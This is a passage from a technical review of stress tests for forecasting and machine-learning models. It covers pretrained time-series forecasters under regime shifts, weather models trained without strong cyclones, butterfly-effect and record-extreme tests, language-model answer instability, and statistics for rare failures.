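They then gave a pretrained model, TabPFN-TS, the dates of changes in real data. For infectious diseases in Thailand around known policy changes, the date reduced the error by about 25% for forecasts made shortly before the change, and the advantage faded once data from the new regime came in. However, the inputs to all versions of the model also included whether the policy was expected to raise or lower cases, and the other policy episodes as examples, including later ones that a forecaster at the time couldn't have had. For US interest rates and share prices, adding the number of days to or from the nearest Federal Reserve announcement also lowered the error.

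### Altering the process to find biases

Jander, van Heeswijk and Mes (2026), in *Causal Analysis for Time Series Foundation Models*, argue that ordinary robustness tests can't find a pretrained forecaster's biases. These tests alter individual readings, which doesn't correspond clearly to a change in trend, season or dependence on the past. They show how much damaged data worsen a model's forecasts, but not what the model gets wrong on clean data. Testing on shifted data is also difficult, because the training data are so large and varied that it is hard to define what counts as a shift.

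The first two objections apply to the fault tests in the previous section but not to all earlier work, because Lin et al. and Sprangers et al. also changed the generating process. An evaluator can avoid the third objection by comparing two conditions within one dataset, as the traffic study below does.

Jander and colleagues varied one parameter at a time in six artificial processes, using the same 50 sets of random noise for every parameter value. Chronos-2 and TimesFM-2.5 received 200 steps as context and forecast the next 200. The researchers then measured a property, such as the wavelength, in both the context and the forecast.

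| Process | What they varied | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Random walk with drift | Average step, −0.05 to 0.05 | Chronos-2 kept the drift, TimesFM-2.5 pulled it towards zero |
| Autoregressive process | Dependence on the previous value, −0.5 to 0.98 | Both forecasts were nearly flat |
| Sine wave | Wavelength, 5 to 100 steps | Both kept the wavelength |
| Alternating slope | Steps between reversals, 5 to 100 | Chronos-2 failed from 50, TimesFM-2.5 from 25 |
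| Build-up and reset | Threshold for a reset, 5 to 100 | Chronos-2 kept the pattern, TimesFM-2.5 lost it from 50 |
| Fractional Brownian motion | How strongly trends persist | Both forecasts were too smooth |

They conclude that both models overestimate persistence, which is how strongly a series follows its recent past. But they compared the forecasts with the context instead of with an ideal forecast, which can look very different from the context. If each value is 0.6 times the previous one plus noise, the best forecast ten steps ahead is only 0.6% of the latest value, so an ideal forecast also becomes nearly flat. The measured persistence of a nearly flat forecast depends on fluctuations too small to affect the error. The smoothness in the last row isn't a fault either, because the jagged part of that process is mostly unpredictable.

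Jander and colleagues recommend Chronos-2 for series with drift because it preserves the drift better, but it may be the wrong choice if forecasts are judged by squared error. The largest drift was 0.05 per step, and the noise had a standard deviation of 1. Over 200 steps, the measured drift has a standard error of about 0.07, which is larger than the drift itself. Using the measured drift in the forecast adds about 200 to the expected squared error at the 200th step, while assuming no drift adds at most 100. By this measure, it is sensible for a model to shrink the drift towards zero.

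The alternating slope provides better evidence of a fault. The noise was very small, and when the slope reverses every 25 steps, the context contains seven reversals, enough for an ideal predictor to continue the pattern. When it reverses every 100 steps, the context contains only one, and no model could predict when the next is due. Jander and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the time between reversals from the effect of the number visible.

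The build-up process is harder to interpret because the published formula doesn't seem to match what the researchers ran. Under that formula, the series rises by about 0.24 per step, so it wouldn't reach a threshold of 50 within the context, but they report measured thresholds of up to 100 there.

### Whether the size of a shift predicts the harm

A company that monitors a forecaster may measure how much new data differ from old data and investigate when the difference is large. Bishi and colleagues tested whether this works for the nine traffic shifts from the first section, using Chronos-2 and TimesFM as released.

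They measured the size of a change mainly by the Wasserstein-1 distance. For two sets with the same number of readings, this is the average absolute difference between readings of the same rank after each set is sorted. They also used the difference between the two averages and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is the largest gap between the shares of readings below any given value. All three measures ignore the order of the readings. The measure of harm was the percentage change in mean absolute error.

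The largest shifts were not the most harmful. On the San Diego dataset, the distance between peak and off-peak hours was 142 vehicles per 15 minutes, and both models' errors fell by about a third. The distance between weekdays and weekends was 55, the smallest for that dataset, but errors rose by 29% for Chronos-2 and 8% for TimesFM. Across the nine shifts, the rank correlation between distance and harm was −0.47 (p = 0.20).

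Nine shifts are too few to rule out a moderate positive relationship, and the result depends on how one measures harm. Light traffic produces smaller absolute errors. In San Diego's off-peak hours, for example, Chronos-2's absolute error fell, but its error relative to the traffic volume rose by 63%. When Bishi and colleagues measured how much accuracy the models lost relative to a historical average, the correlation between distance and harm was 0.02. Distance was not a useful warning of harm under any of their measures. An earlier study they cite found a correlation above 0.6 between distance and error, but it compared separate datasets, not conditions within one.

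They attribute the mismatch to the rescaling described in the first section. If f is the forecaster, then for any positive a and any b,

f(a × x + b) = a × f(x) + b.

Adding 1,000 to every reading in the context and the target therefore gives a distance of 1,000 but leaves the error unchanged. The formula covers only changes that affect the whole context and the target in the same way. If the level jumps just before the forecast, most of the context is still at the old level, so rescaling can't remove the difference.

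This could explain the weekend failure, in which Chronos-2's error rose by 67% on Saturdays but only 2% on Sundays. The context covered 128 hours, so on Saturday it consisted almost entirely of weekdays, while on Sunday it included Saturday. Bishi and colleagues found that shorter contexts didn't solve the problem, but they didn't try one long enough to include the previous weekend. Updating Chronos-2 on each new context raised its weekend error from 26.1 to 27.8. A simple rule that used Chronos-2 on weekdays and the historical average at weekends reduced it to 21.6.

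### Electricity demand during the 2020 lockdowns

When France went into lockdown in March 2020, electricity demand fell and each day's demand pattern began to resemble a Saturday's. *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France* (Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude, 2020) measured how well forecasting models performed after this change.

Their standard model was a type used by EDF, the main French electricity provider. It adds up the effects of the calendar, the temperature, and demand one day and one week earlier. They fitted it to data up to August 2019. The adaptive versions used a Kalman filter, which adjusts the weight of each effect whenever new demand data arrive. One version also allowed a sudden large change in the weights at the start of the lockdown. The table shows the average percentage error.

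| Model | 1 September–15 March | 16 March–15 April | 16 April–7 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 1.39 | 4.83 | 3.12 |
| Kalman filter | 1.26 | 3.66 | 1.89 |
| Kalman filter with the break date | – | 2.73 | 1.62 |
| Weighted combination of models | 1.28 | 2.54 | 1.49 |

The standard model's error rose to 3.5 times its earlier level in the first month and was still more than twice its earlier level in the following weeks. The Kalman filter, which was given the break date, had an error of about 2.2 times and then 1.3 times its earlier level over the same periods. These averages show that most of the recovery took weeks, but not exactly how long recovery took.

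Forecasting was hardest in the first days, because there were almost no French lockdown data to adapt to. Italy had locked down a week earlier, so Obst and colleagues transferred the changes in demand there to the French model. On the first two days, this reduced the root mean squared error to 1,984 megawatts, compared with 3,005 for the standard model and 2,674 for the Kalman filter with the break date. But Italian demand later recovered faster than French demand, and the version that relied only on Italian data had an error of 6.09% in the last period, about twice that of the standard model.

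Adapting the model still improved forecasts almost a year later. *State-Space Models Win the IEEE DataPort Competition* (de Vilmarest and Goude, 2021) describes a contest to forecast demand in an undisclosed location where demand averaged 1,100 megawatts. From 18 January to 16 February 2021, a linear model fitted to data from before 2020 had a mean absolute error of 22.8 megawatts, compared with 11.2 for the same model with a fast Kalman filter. Both versions also included a correction based on the latest errors, so even the first adapted somewhat. The fast filter was not the best choice on earlier data, as one would expect if the best speed of adaptation depends on how quickly demand is changing.

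The winning team faced the same trade-off. During the contest they repeatedly changed their method in response to recent results, and finished with an error of 10.84 megawatts. If they had kept their first method throughout, the error would have been 10.51 megawatts.

### Comparing simulated and real changes

The real cases agree with the simulations on several points. Errors jump at the break, adaptive methods recover sooner, and knowing the date of the break usually helps. In France, knowing the date lowered the Kalman filter's error by a quarter in the first month. But using the date can also increase the error. In the 2021 contest, a small neural network's error was 22.9 megawatts with a filter that assumed constant weights, and 35.4 megawatts when the same filter was restarted in March 2020. A possible reason is that the restarted filter fitted a single set of weights to both the lockdown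 and the recovery.

Most simulated breaks are also simpler than a lockdown, which changed the daily pattern of demand as well as its level. A model that treated every day as a Saturday had an error of 6.09% in the first month, worse than the standard model. Adding it still improved the combination of models, because it predicted too little demand while the others predicted too much. A test that only shifts the level of demand wouldn't reveal this benefit.

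Nobody can calculate the ideal forecast for the lockdown either, so it is unclear how much of the 4.83% error was avoidable. There is also no spring 2020 without a lockdown to compare against, and the earlier period in the table is mostly autumn and winter, when demand may be easier or harder to predict.

Altering real series can bring the two kinds of test closer together. In *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) strengthen a feature of a real series, such as its trend, in both the context and the target. They then score how closely the change in the forecast matches the change in the target, where 0 is an exact match and 1 is the score for ignoring the change. If the target rises by 10 at every step and the forecast by 6, the score is 0.4. They report that models chosen by this score did better on corresponding real data than models chosen by overall rank. But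 the method strengthens patterns already in the series, so it can't introduce a new kind of disruption, such as a lockdown.

None of these studies ran the same forecaster on a real break and on a simulated copy of it. An evaluator could take French demand from spring 2019, impose the drop and the Saturday-like days of 2020, and compare each model's errors and recovery with those in the real lockdown. If the models ranked the same in both, evaluators would have more reason to trust simulations of events that haven't happened yet. Developers of pretrained forecasters would first have to remove the 2020 data from training, as researchers have done with extreme events in weather models.

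## Withholding extreme events from weather models

An evaluator can measure how much a model depends on examples of an event by training one version with those examples and one without, then testing both on the event. If the training is otherwise identical, any difference between their forecasts comes from the missing examples. Researchers have done this with tropical cyclones (hurricanes and typhoons).

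Traditional weather models solve the equations of physics on a global grid. A learned weather model replaces the equations with a neural network. The network takes the state of the atmosphere (pressure, wind, temperature and humidity at each grid point), predicts the state some hours later, and repeats the step using its own prediction as input. Most learned models train on about 40 years of ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. Those years contain few of the worst storms. Climate scientists use the term "gray swan" for an extreme event that is physically possible but absent from the record.

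### Training without strong cyclones

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, used FourCastNet, a learned model that works in six-hour steps. They measured a cyclone's strength by the air pressure at its centre, which averages about 1,013 hectopascals (hPa) at sea level and is lower in stronger storms. From the ERA5 data for 1979–2015 they made five training sets:

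- **Full:** all the data.
- **No strong cyclones:** no moment when the pressure anywhere in the tropics was below 988 hPa. This removed 25% of the data and roughly all storms of Category 3 to 5, the top three of five hurricane categories.
- **Random removal:** the same amount of data removed, but with every strong cyclone kept.
- **One ocean removed (two sets):** no strong cyclones in the western Pacific, or none in the North Atlantic.

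The random removal controls for having less data. The researchers trained five models on each set, starting from different random parameters. They tested the models on 20 cyclones from 2018–2023 whose pressure in ERA5 fell below 970 hPa, their threshold for Category 5, using 51 slightly different starting states per storm.

The models trained on the full and randomly reduced sets forecast the storms' growth fairly well, although the predicted storms were somewhat too weak. The models trained without strong cyclones predicted that the pressure would fall much more slowly after reaching about 988 hPa and barely get below 980. When the forecast started a day after the real storm had passed 988 hPa, these models predicted that it would weaken. In 2023, Hurricane Lee's winds increased by 140 km/h in a day, but every forecast by these models kept its pressure above 980 hPa for five days, which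 would have made it a much weaker storm.

The usual scores didn't reveal the problem. According to the study's supporting information, removing strong cyclones from the training data made little difference to forecasts of global weather, of weaker cyclones, or even of the paths of the Category 5 storms. A cyclone's path depends mainly on the large-scale winds that carry it, which are not rare.

The models had also trained on many pressures below 988 hPa, because winter storms outside the tropics often reach them. But those storms get their energy from contrasts between warm and cold air, while tropical cyclones get theirs from heat released when water vapour condenses. Wind and pressure are related differently in the two, and training on winter storms didn't help the models predict tropical cyclones.

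Sun and colleagues also checked a physical law. Above the layer of air near the surface, the forces on the air circling a cyclone approximately balance:

g × ∂Z/∂r = V²/r + f × V.

Here g is gravity, Z is the height of a surface of constant pressure, r is the distance from the centre, V is the wind speed around it and f measures the effect of the Earth's rotation. The storms in ERA5 fit this law. Within about 200 km of the centre, the full-data models' forecasts deviated from it about as much as those of the models trained without strong cyclones. So the full-data models' better intensity forecasts are not evidence that they had learned this law.

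### Storms missing from one ocean

The models that lacked strong cyclones from only one ocean did much better. They forecast that every test storm in that ocean would intensify, and they predicted pressures well below 970 hPa for many of them. For 3 of the 13 storms in the western Pacific, they did about as well as the full-data models. These results surprised Sun and colleagues, because the inputs implicitly identify the location, so the network could have learned separate rules for each ocean.

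The models still did worse overall than those trained on all the data, possibly because they had fewer strong storms to learn from. About half of the strong-cyclone data came from the western Pacific, compared with about 9% from the North Atlantic. A further control could remove the same number of strong cyclones at random from all oceans, to separate the effect of the number of storms from the effect of their location.

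### How the removal may exaggerate the failure

Training used two six-hour steps at a time, so the researchers also had to remove the 12 hours before each drop below 988 hPa. Every tropical storm left in the data therefore stayed above that pressure for at least the next 12 hours. A storm at 990 hPa might be strengthening rapidly, but in the edited record no such storm went on to fall below 988 hPa. Even an ideal predictor fitted to this record would predict that storms stop strengthening before they reach that pressure.

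An unedited record also has a strongest storm, but few others come close to it in strength, so the false pattern is much weaker. The experiment shows that FourCastNet needs examples of strong tropical cyclones, but it probably overstates how badly a model trained on the full record would forecast a storm slightly stronger than any in it. For a fairer test, researchers could simulate several centuries of weather with a physics-based climate model, train a forecasting model on a few decades of the simulation, and test it on storms stronger than any in those decades.

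The study also covers only one learned model and one kind of extreme. Sun and colleagues speculate that other learned models would have the same weakness because they are trained in a similar way.

### Disturbing an average atmosphere

A model can also face an unfamiliar situation without any change to its training. Hakim and Masanam (2023), in *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, gave Pangu-Weather, another learned model, the average atmosphere for a season, which is smoother than the weather on any real day. The model would normally move away from this average, so they subtracted that movement at every step:

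next state = N(state) − (N(average) − average),

where N is one step of the model. The average then stays constant, and any change must come from a disturbance the researchers add. They expected a local disturbance to affect the whole globe at once, because nothing in training prevented it. Instead, it spread gradually in all four experiments:

- Weak, steady heating in the tropics produced the nearby wind pattern that theory predicts, and waves that travelled to higher latitudes.
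- A disturbance over the North Pacific grew into realistic winter storms with fronts. The same test in summer conditions produced much weaker storms.
- When the researchers added a region of low pressure without any wind, air first flowed towards it. The flow then turned, as it should on a rotating planet, and after about six hours it ran around the low.
- A small low-pressure area in the tropical Atlantic grew into a hurricane only if its pressure was at least about 5 hPa below its surroundings. With humidity set to zero, even a strong one died out.

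Pangu-Weather has no explicit rule that hurricanes need moist air, so the last result suggests that it learned this from data. But completely dry air is also a very strange input, and the model may react this way to strange inputs in general. The researchers could have checked for this by making an equally large change that shouldn't weaken a hurricane.

Hakim and Masanam compared the results with theory and earlier studies, not with a physics-based model run from the same states. The experiments are therefore good evidence that the model's responses have the right form and rough timing, but weaker evidence that they have the right size. The results are compatible with the cyclone failures, partly because the two studies used different models. The tests also differed, so even a single model could respond plausibly to the disturbances and badly underpredict the cyclones. The disturbances were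 modest ones in an unusually calm atmosphere, while the removed cyclones were stronger than any tropical storm left in the training data.

Researchers can also search for starting states that lead to an extreme event. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) made small changes to the conditions before Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022. In their altered forecast, the storm turned west like Hurricane Sandy in 2012, and its pressure fell more than 20 hPa below Sandy's. The search resembles the adversarial attacks on forecasters described earlier, so it could find errors in the weather model as easily as real dangers. Running the altered state in an independent physics-based model would help tell them apart.

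### Whether tiny differences grow

Nobody knows the exact state of the atmosphere, so forecasters run a model from several slightly different starting states to produce a set of forecasts called an ensemble. The spread of the ensemble indicates how uncertain the forecast is. In physics-based simulations, even tiny differences grow extremely fast in areas of thunderstorms and then spread to larger scales. This butterfly effect limits weather forecasts to about two weeks, however accurate the measurements are.

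Selz and Craig (2023), in *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, looked for this growth in Pangu-Weather and in ICON, a physics-based model. They started both models with differences as large as today's real uncertainty, and then with differences a thousand times smaller. They measured the spread as

var(u) + var(v),

the variances of the east–west and north–south wind across the ensemble.

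With realistic differences in starting conditions, the two models behaved similarly, although Pangu-Weather's spread after three days was only about half of ICON's. With tiny differences, ICON's spread grew enormously within hours, while Pangu-Weather's only tripled in three days and ended up about 100,000 times too small. Such slow growth wrongly implies that better measurements could extend forecasts without limit. The test used a single starting date, but the choice of date is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

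The fault matters little for current forecasts. Selz and Craig explain that the butterfly effect would start to dominate only if uncertainty about the starting state fell to 10–20% of its present level. The fault matters more to researchers who want to use a learned model to study how far ahead weather can be predicted.

Selz and Craig (2026) tested six learned models in a follow-up study, *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* Some again showed no fast growth. Others showed fast growth, but only because of numerical noise in the computation, and for some models the result depended on the type of processor. Models whose growth came from this noise would still have passed a test that measured only the speed of growth.

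### Why an accurate model may miss the butterfly effect

In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) trace the missing butterfly effect to training data that leave out small, fast processes. They tested this on Lorenz 96, a simple artificial system, with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. Networks trained only on the slow variables, at long time steps, forecast accurately but had no butterfly effect. In networks trained on all the variables at the shortest time step, small initial errors grew rapidly, much as they do in Lorenz 96 itself, but forecast errors were about seven times as large. The researchers conclude that the first kind of network learns how small processes affect large ones without inheriting the small processes' fast-growing errors.

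They found a similar pattern in Pangu-Weather, which has separate networks for steps of 1, 3, 6 and 24 hours. The 24-hour network made useful forecasts for 9.3 days and showed no butterfly effect. The 1-hour network showed something like it, but its forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days. However, the 1-hour network needs 24 times as many steps for the same period, so accumulated errors could explain much of its lower accuracy. It also produced too much variation at the smallest scales, which the researchers call a warning sign.

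If their explanation is right, the same gaps in the data make these models accurate and cause them to fail the butterfly test, so failing the test is poor evidence that a model's ordinary forecasts are bad.

### Record-breaking heat, cold and wind

Researchers can use real record-breaking weather to test a model on extremes without retraining it. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) defined a record as a value beyond any in ERA5 for the same place and calendar month from 1979 to 2017. By this definition, 2020 had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. One heatwave can break records at many neighbouring grid points, so the number of independent events is much smaller.

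Zhang and colleagues compared three learned models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi, with HRES, a detailed physics-based forecast from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). The learned models mostly had lower errors than HRES over the whole year, but HRES had lower errors for record-breaking heat, cold and wind at almost all forecast lengths. The learned models also forecast too few records, and the further a reading exceeded the old record, the more they underestimated it. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models behave as if their forecasts had a soft cap near the old record.

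In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat extremes*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) call it unfair to compare HRES with learned models trained to minimise squared error. That training makes the models predict the average of the possible outcomes, while HRES predicts one possible outcome.

Suppose tomorrow's temperature is equally likely to be 36°C or 42°C, and the record is 40°C. The best forecast under squared error is 39°C. A model that gives this forecast never predicts a record, although one occurs half the time. This could explain why the learned models forecast too few records.

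HRES produces a single outcome rather than an average, but that doesn't explain its lower errors on records. Suppose a day is equally likely to reach 36°C or 42°C. On the days that reach 42°C, a forecast that picks one of the two at random has a mean squared error of 18, compared with 9 for a forecast of 39°C. Producing a single outcome should therefore have made HRES look worse on records. Wessel and colleagues report that HRES was warmer than the average of ECMWF's ensemble in more than 80% of records, whereas a random member would be warmer about half the time, so HRES must have had some other advantage over the ensemble. The ensemble tended to be too cool, and the scoring data come from the same system as HRES, but the published results don't separate these causes.

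### Comparing whole ensembles

Wessel and colleagues avoid the problem by comparing ensembles with ensembles. They tested two newer learned models, WeatherGen (the operational version of GenCast) and WeatherNext 2, on heat over land in 2022. They also included a version of ECMWF's ensemble with a standard statistical correction. Their main score for whether a record occurs is the Brier score, the average of

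(p − o)²,

where p is the forecast probability of a record and o is 1 if it happens and 0 if not. The first and last rows are for forecasts three days ahead, and the middle row covers forecasts of up to five days.

| Measure for heat records | ECMWF ensemble | Corrected ECMWF | WeatherGen | WeatherNext 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement in Brier score over ECMWF | – | 14% | 21% | 24% |
| Records hotter than every forecast in the ensemble | 39–45% | 9–16% | 11–21% | 9–17% |
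| Observed records per forecast record | 1.48 | 0.72 | about 0.95 | 0.97 |

This result changes the earlier conclusion about heat. The two learned models gave better probabilities than the physics-based ensemble, and they forecast about as many records as occurred. The corrected ensemble missed about as few records as the learned models did, but it forecast too many.

The ranking depends partly on which data count as the truth. The table scores forecasts against the starting states of HRES, which contain 795,818 heat records for 2022. ERA5 contains 622,799, and only 317,268 are in both. When Wessel and colleagues scored the forecasts against ERA5, the ECMWF ensemble had a better Brier score for records three days ahead than either learned model.

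In a more independent check against readings from 5,778 weather stations, WeatherNext 2 improved the Brier score for records by 10% at 72 hours and 19% at 84 hours, and WeatherGen improved it by 7% and 16%. The learned models' advantage held, but it was smaller at 72 hours than in the table. About half of the station records were hotter than every forecast in the learned ensembles, compared with 62–63% for ECMWF's.

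These results cover only heat in a single year, and Wessel and colleagues say the results don't rule out problems with extrapolation. The records are also relative to 1979–2017, so if developers updated the models with later data, as they did for an operational version of GraphCast, some of these temperatures may not have been new to the models.

A record temperature in one place is often ordinary somewhere else, so forecasting it is more like the one-ocean experiment than the removal of strong cyclones worldwide. The unprecedented rainfall in Dubai in 2024 is a similar case, and Zhang and colleagues report that GraphCast predicted it well. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* examines this rainfall as a regional gray swan, an event new to an area but not necessarily to the world.

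### Newer forecasts of cyclones

Learned models have also become better at predicting cyclones. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) evaluates three such models on 178 storms. FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, predicted storm paths better than ECMWF's ensemble for about 90% of 41 storms in 2025. But FourCastNet could predict paths even without training on strong cyclones, so accurate path predictions are little evidence that a model can predict unprecedented intensity.

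*Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* introduces WeatherNext Cyclones, a model that predicts a cyclone's path, strength and size. For storms from 2023 to 2025, its forecasts were on average as accurate as those that leading operational models made at least a day later. This is strong evidence that learned models can predict a cyclone's strength, not just its path. Its developers had added a worldwide database of past cyclones to the training data, so the result doesn't show how well the model would forecast a storm stronger than any in that database. To measure that, they would have to retrain it without the strongest storms.

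## Counting failures

An evaluator can design a stress test well and still draw the wrong conclusion from its results, for example by comparing only averages or by running too few cases to notice a rare error.

### Answers can change while accuracy stays the same

Suppose a language model gets 800 of 1,000 questions right. The evaluator then puts irrelevant text in front of each question and asks again. Now 30 of the right answers turn wrong, and 30 of the wrong answers turn right. Accuracy is still 80%, even though 60 answers, or 6%, have changed.

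Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, found this pattern in eight language models. They put about 10,000 tokens of made-up words in front of questions from four benchmarks. Each word was three to eight random letters, so the text couldn't contain any hint of the answer. Each model answered every question 20 times without the extra text and 20 times with it, twice for each of ten texts. The researchers switched reasoning off or set it as low as possible.

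For each question, let Δ be the share of right answers with the text minus the share without it. The average of Δ over all questions is the change in accuracy. The researchers also calculated

instability = average of |Δ|,

which counts gains and losses alike, and the average loss among the tenth of questions that lost the most. The table gives some of their results for MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions. Accuracy is in percent and the other columns are in percentage points, with the last two corrected for random variation.

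| Model | Accuracy without the text | Change in accuracy | Instability | Loss in the worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.2 | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.2 | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.0 | 0.0 | 4.3 | 19.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 81.7 | +2.3 | 5.9 | 17.6 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 74.9 | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |

GPT-4.1's overall accuracy didn't change, but it lost about 20 points on the worst-affected tenth of the questions. On other benchmarks, overall accuracy rose by 8.5 points for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and fell by 5.9 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

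The instability score may understate the effect of any single text, because Δ is an average over ten texts. If half of the texts help with a question and the other half do equal harm, the question's Δ is zero.

The affected questions differed from model to model. On MMLU-Pro, the average correlation between two models' changes was 0.00. Random variation doesn't explain this, because the changes in two halves of the same model's runs had an average correlation of 0.73. An evaluator therefore can't find the fragile questions with one model and reuse the list for another.

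When GPT-4.1 wrote out its reasoning, its instability on MMLU-Pro fell from 4.3 to 1.3 and its loss in the worst tenth fell from 19.7 to 6.4. The table therefore probably overstates the problem for people who use these models with reasoning switched on.

### Repeating the original test as a control

Language models usually choose their tokens partly at random, so an answer can change even if the question doesn't. If a model has a probability p of answering a question correctly, the chance that one of two identical runs is right and the other wrong is

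2 × p × (1 − p).

The chance that an answer changes between runs is 18% for p = 0.9 and 50% for p = 0.5. In the example with 1,000 questions, 120 questions with p = 0.5 would produce about 60 changes on average between two identical runs. The evaluator can't attribute the 60 changes to the irrelevant text without first running the original questions twice and counting how many answers change.

Averaging over many runs reduces this noise but doesn't remove it. With 20 runs in each condition, a question with p = 0.5 shows an apparent change of about 12.5 percentage points on average, even if the text has no effect. These chance changes largely cancel out in the change in accuracy, but they add up in the instability score because it doesn't depend on the direction of each change.

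Zhang and colleagues estimated the noise by drawing both conditions from the runs without extra text, then subtracted it from their scores. For GPT-5.5 on MMLU-Pro, noise accounted for 2.2 of the 4.6 points of measured instability, and for 10.6 of the 20.6 points lost in the worst tenth. Without this correction, the model would have looked about twice as fragile.

Noise can also create a false pattern. When the researchers measured uncertainty and answer changes partly from the same runs, the model's uncertainty on a question correlated strongly with how much its answers changed. When they used separate runs for each, the correlation fell to 0.21.

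### Changing the wording

*FLUKE* (Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues, 2025) made small changes to the wording of test questions instead of adding irrelevant text. GPT-4o applied up to 17 kinds of change, such as misspelling a word or turning an active sentence into a passive one. People then checked the results, which left about 100 examples of each kind for each task. If a change altered the right answer, as adding "not" often does, the model being tested had to give the new answer.

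The score is the percentage of examples where the model went from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The table shows some of GPT-5's scores.

| Change | School mathematics | Following instructions | Working out what a pronoun refers to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling | 1.0 | 6.2 | 7.1 |
| Active to passive | 1.0 | 6.0 | 9.5 |
| Casual style | 4.0 | 9.0 | 14.0 |
| Negation | 7.0 | 23.0 | 22.4 |
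| Average of all changes tested | 1.6 | 8.8 | 7.7 |

Negation had the largest effect on all three tasks, but the effects of other changes varied by task. On average across all models and tasks, natural rewording changed more answers than spelling mistakes and similar damage did. A test that only adds typing errors would therefore miss much of the problem.

The score doesn't subtract the changes that repeated runs of the original wording would produce. This matters most for instruction-following tasks, where the model writes a new text each time. The samples are also small. If 7 of 100 answers change, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 3% to 14%, so GPT-5's 7% on negated mathematics problems isn't clearly better than DeepSeek R1's 9%.

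A stricter method groups the variants of a question and counts a group as a success only if the model answers every variant correctly. Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023), in *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, found that the language model Flan-T5-11B scored far lower on this measure than on the original questions. Such a gap arises partly because a group gives the model more chances to fail. A model that gets each of four variants right 90% of the time, independently, gets all four right only 66% of the time. The evaluator should compare the result with the rate expected from independent errors before concluding that the wording caused the extra failures.

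### Errors too rare to appear in the test

If a model fails with probability p on each of n independent trials, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives approximately

p = 3 / n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 trials without a failure, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. To show that it is below 0.1%, they need 3,000 trials without a failure.

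Each failure raises the limit.

| Failures observed | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 / n |
| 1 | 4.7 / n |
| 2 | 6.3 / n |
| 5 | 10.5 / n |

With two failures in 3,000 trials, for example, the observed rate is 0.07%, but the true rate could be as high as 0.21%.

These limits hold only if the trials are independent and represent the conditions in which people will use the model. Suppose an evaluator scores 3,000 forecasts, 100 for each of 30 storms, and finds no failures. If the model tends to get a whole storm right or wrong, the evaluator has about 30 independent trials, and the upper limit is about 10% instead of 0.1%.

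Reusing test cases causes a similar problem. If a developer fixes the model after each failure and runs the same cases again, the model will eventually pass all of them, but the formula no longer applies. The developer has to test the final version on new cases.

### Small error rates over many steps

A model that rarely errs on a single step can still fail often on long sequences. If each of n steps has an independent error probability p, the chance of at least one error is

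1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each step independently has a 0.1% chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure in 100 steps is 9.5%. In the compression test on taxi routes, each pair with a very distant destination involved about 2,500 steps, so a rejection rate of 0.03% per step would cause about half of those pairs to fail.

Errors are often not independent. If the error rate at each of 100 steps is 0.1%, the chance of at least one error lies somewhere between 0.1% and 10%:

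- It is 10% if no sequence ever contains more than one error.
- It is about 1.1% if errors always come in unbroken runs of ten.
- It is 0.1% if the model gets either every step wrong or none.

Clustered errors therefore spoil fewer sequences, but each spoiled sequence contains more errors. Independent errors spoil 9.5% of sequences, which is close to the maximum, so assuming independence is cautious as long as the error rate per step is correct.

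Evaluators often underestimate the error rate per step because they measure it on short sequences. If the true rate rises steadily from 0.1% at the first step to 0.5% at the hundredth, the chance of at least one error is about 26%. A model that runs on its own output may also make more errors after its first one, which makes imperfect sequences worse but doesn't change the chance of a perfect one. Some errors do no lasting harm, because later steps correct them. The safest method is to run complete sequences of realistic length and count how many end in failure.

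### Training the same model again

Training usually involves random choices, such as the starting parameters and the order of the data. A number called the seed determines these choices, so a developer who trains the same design twice with different seeds gets two different models. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models with similar held-out scores. These models can behave very differently under stress, and the held-out score gives the developer no reason to prefer one to another.

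One of their examples is an epidemic forecast that depends on the transmission rate β and the number of days D that a person stays infectious. Early in an epidemic, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, so early data determine only this difference. For example, β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 0.7 with D = 2 both give growth of 0.2 per day and fit the early data equally well. But at the epidemic's peak, 30% of the population is infectious if D = 10, compared with 4.5% if D = 2. In the researchers' simulation, the predicted peaks differed by orders of magnitude.

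They found similar differences among 50 large neural networks trained to classify images, which differed only in their seed. On ordinary images, accuracy averaged 75.9% with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated images, it averaged 19.7% with a standard deviation of 2.4 points.

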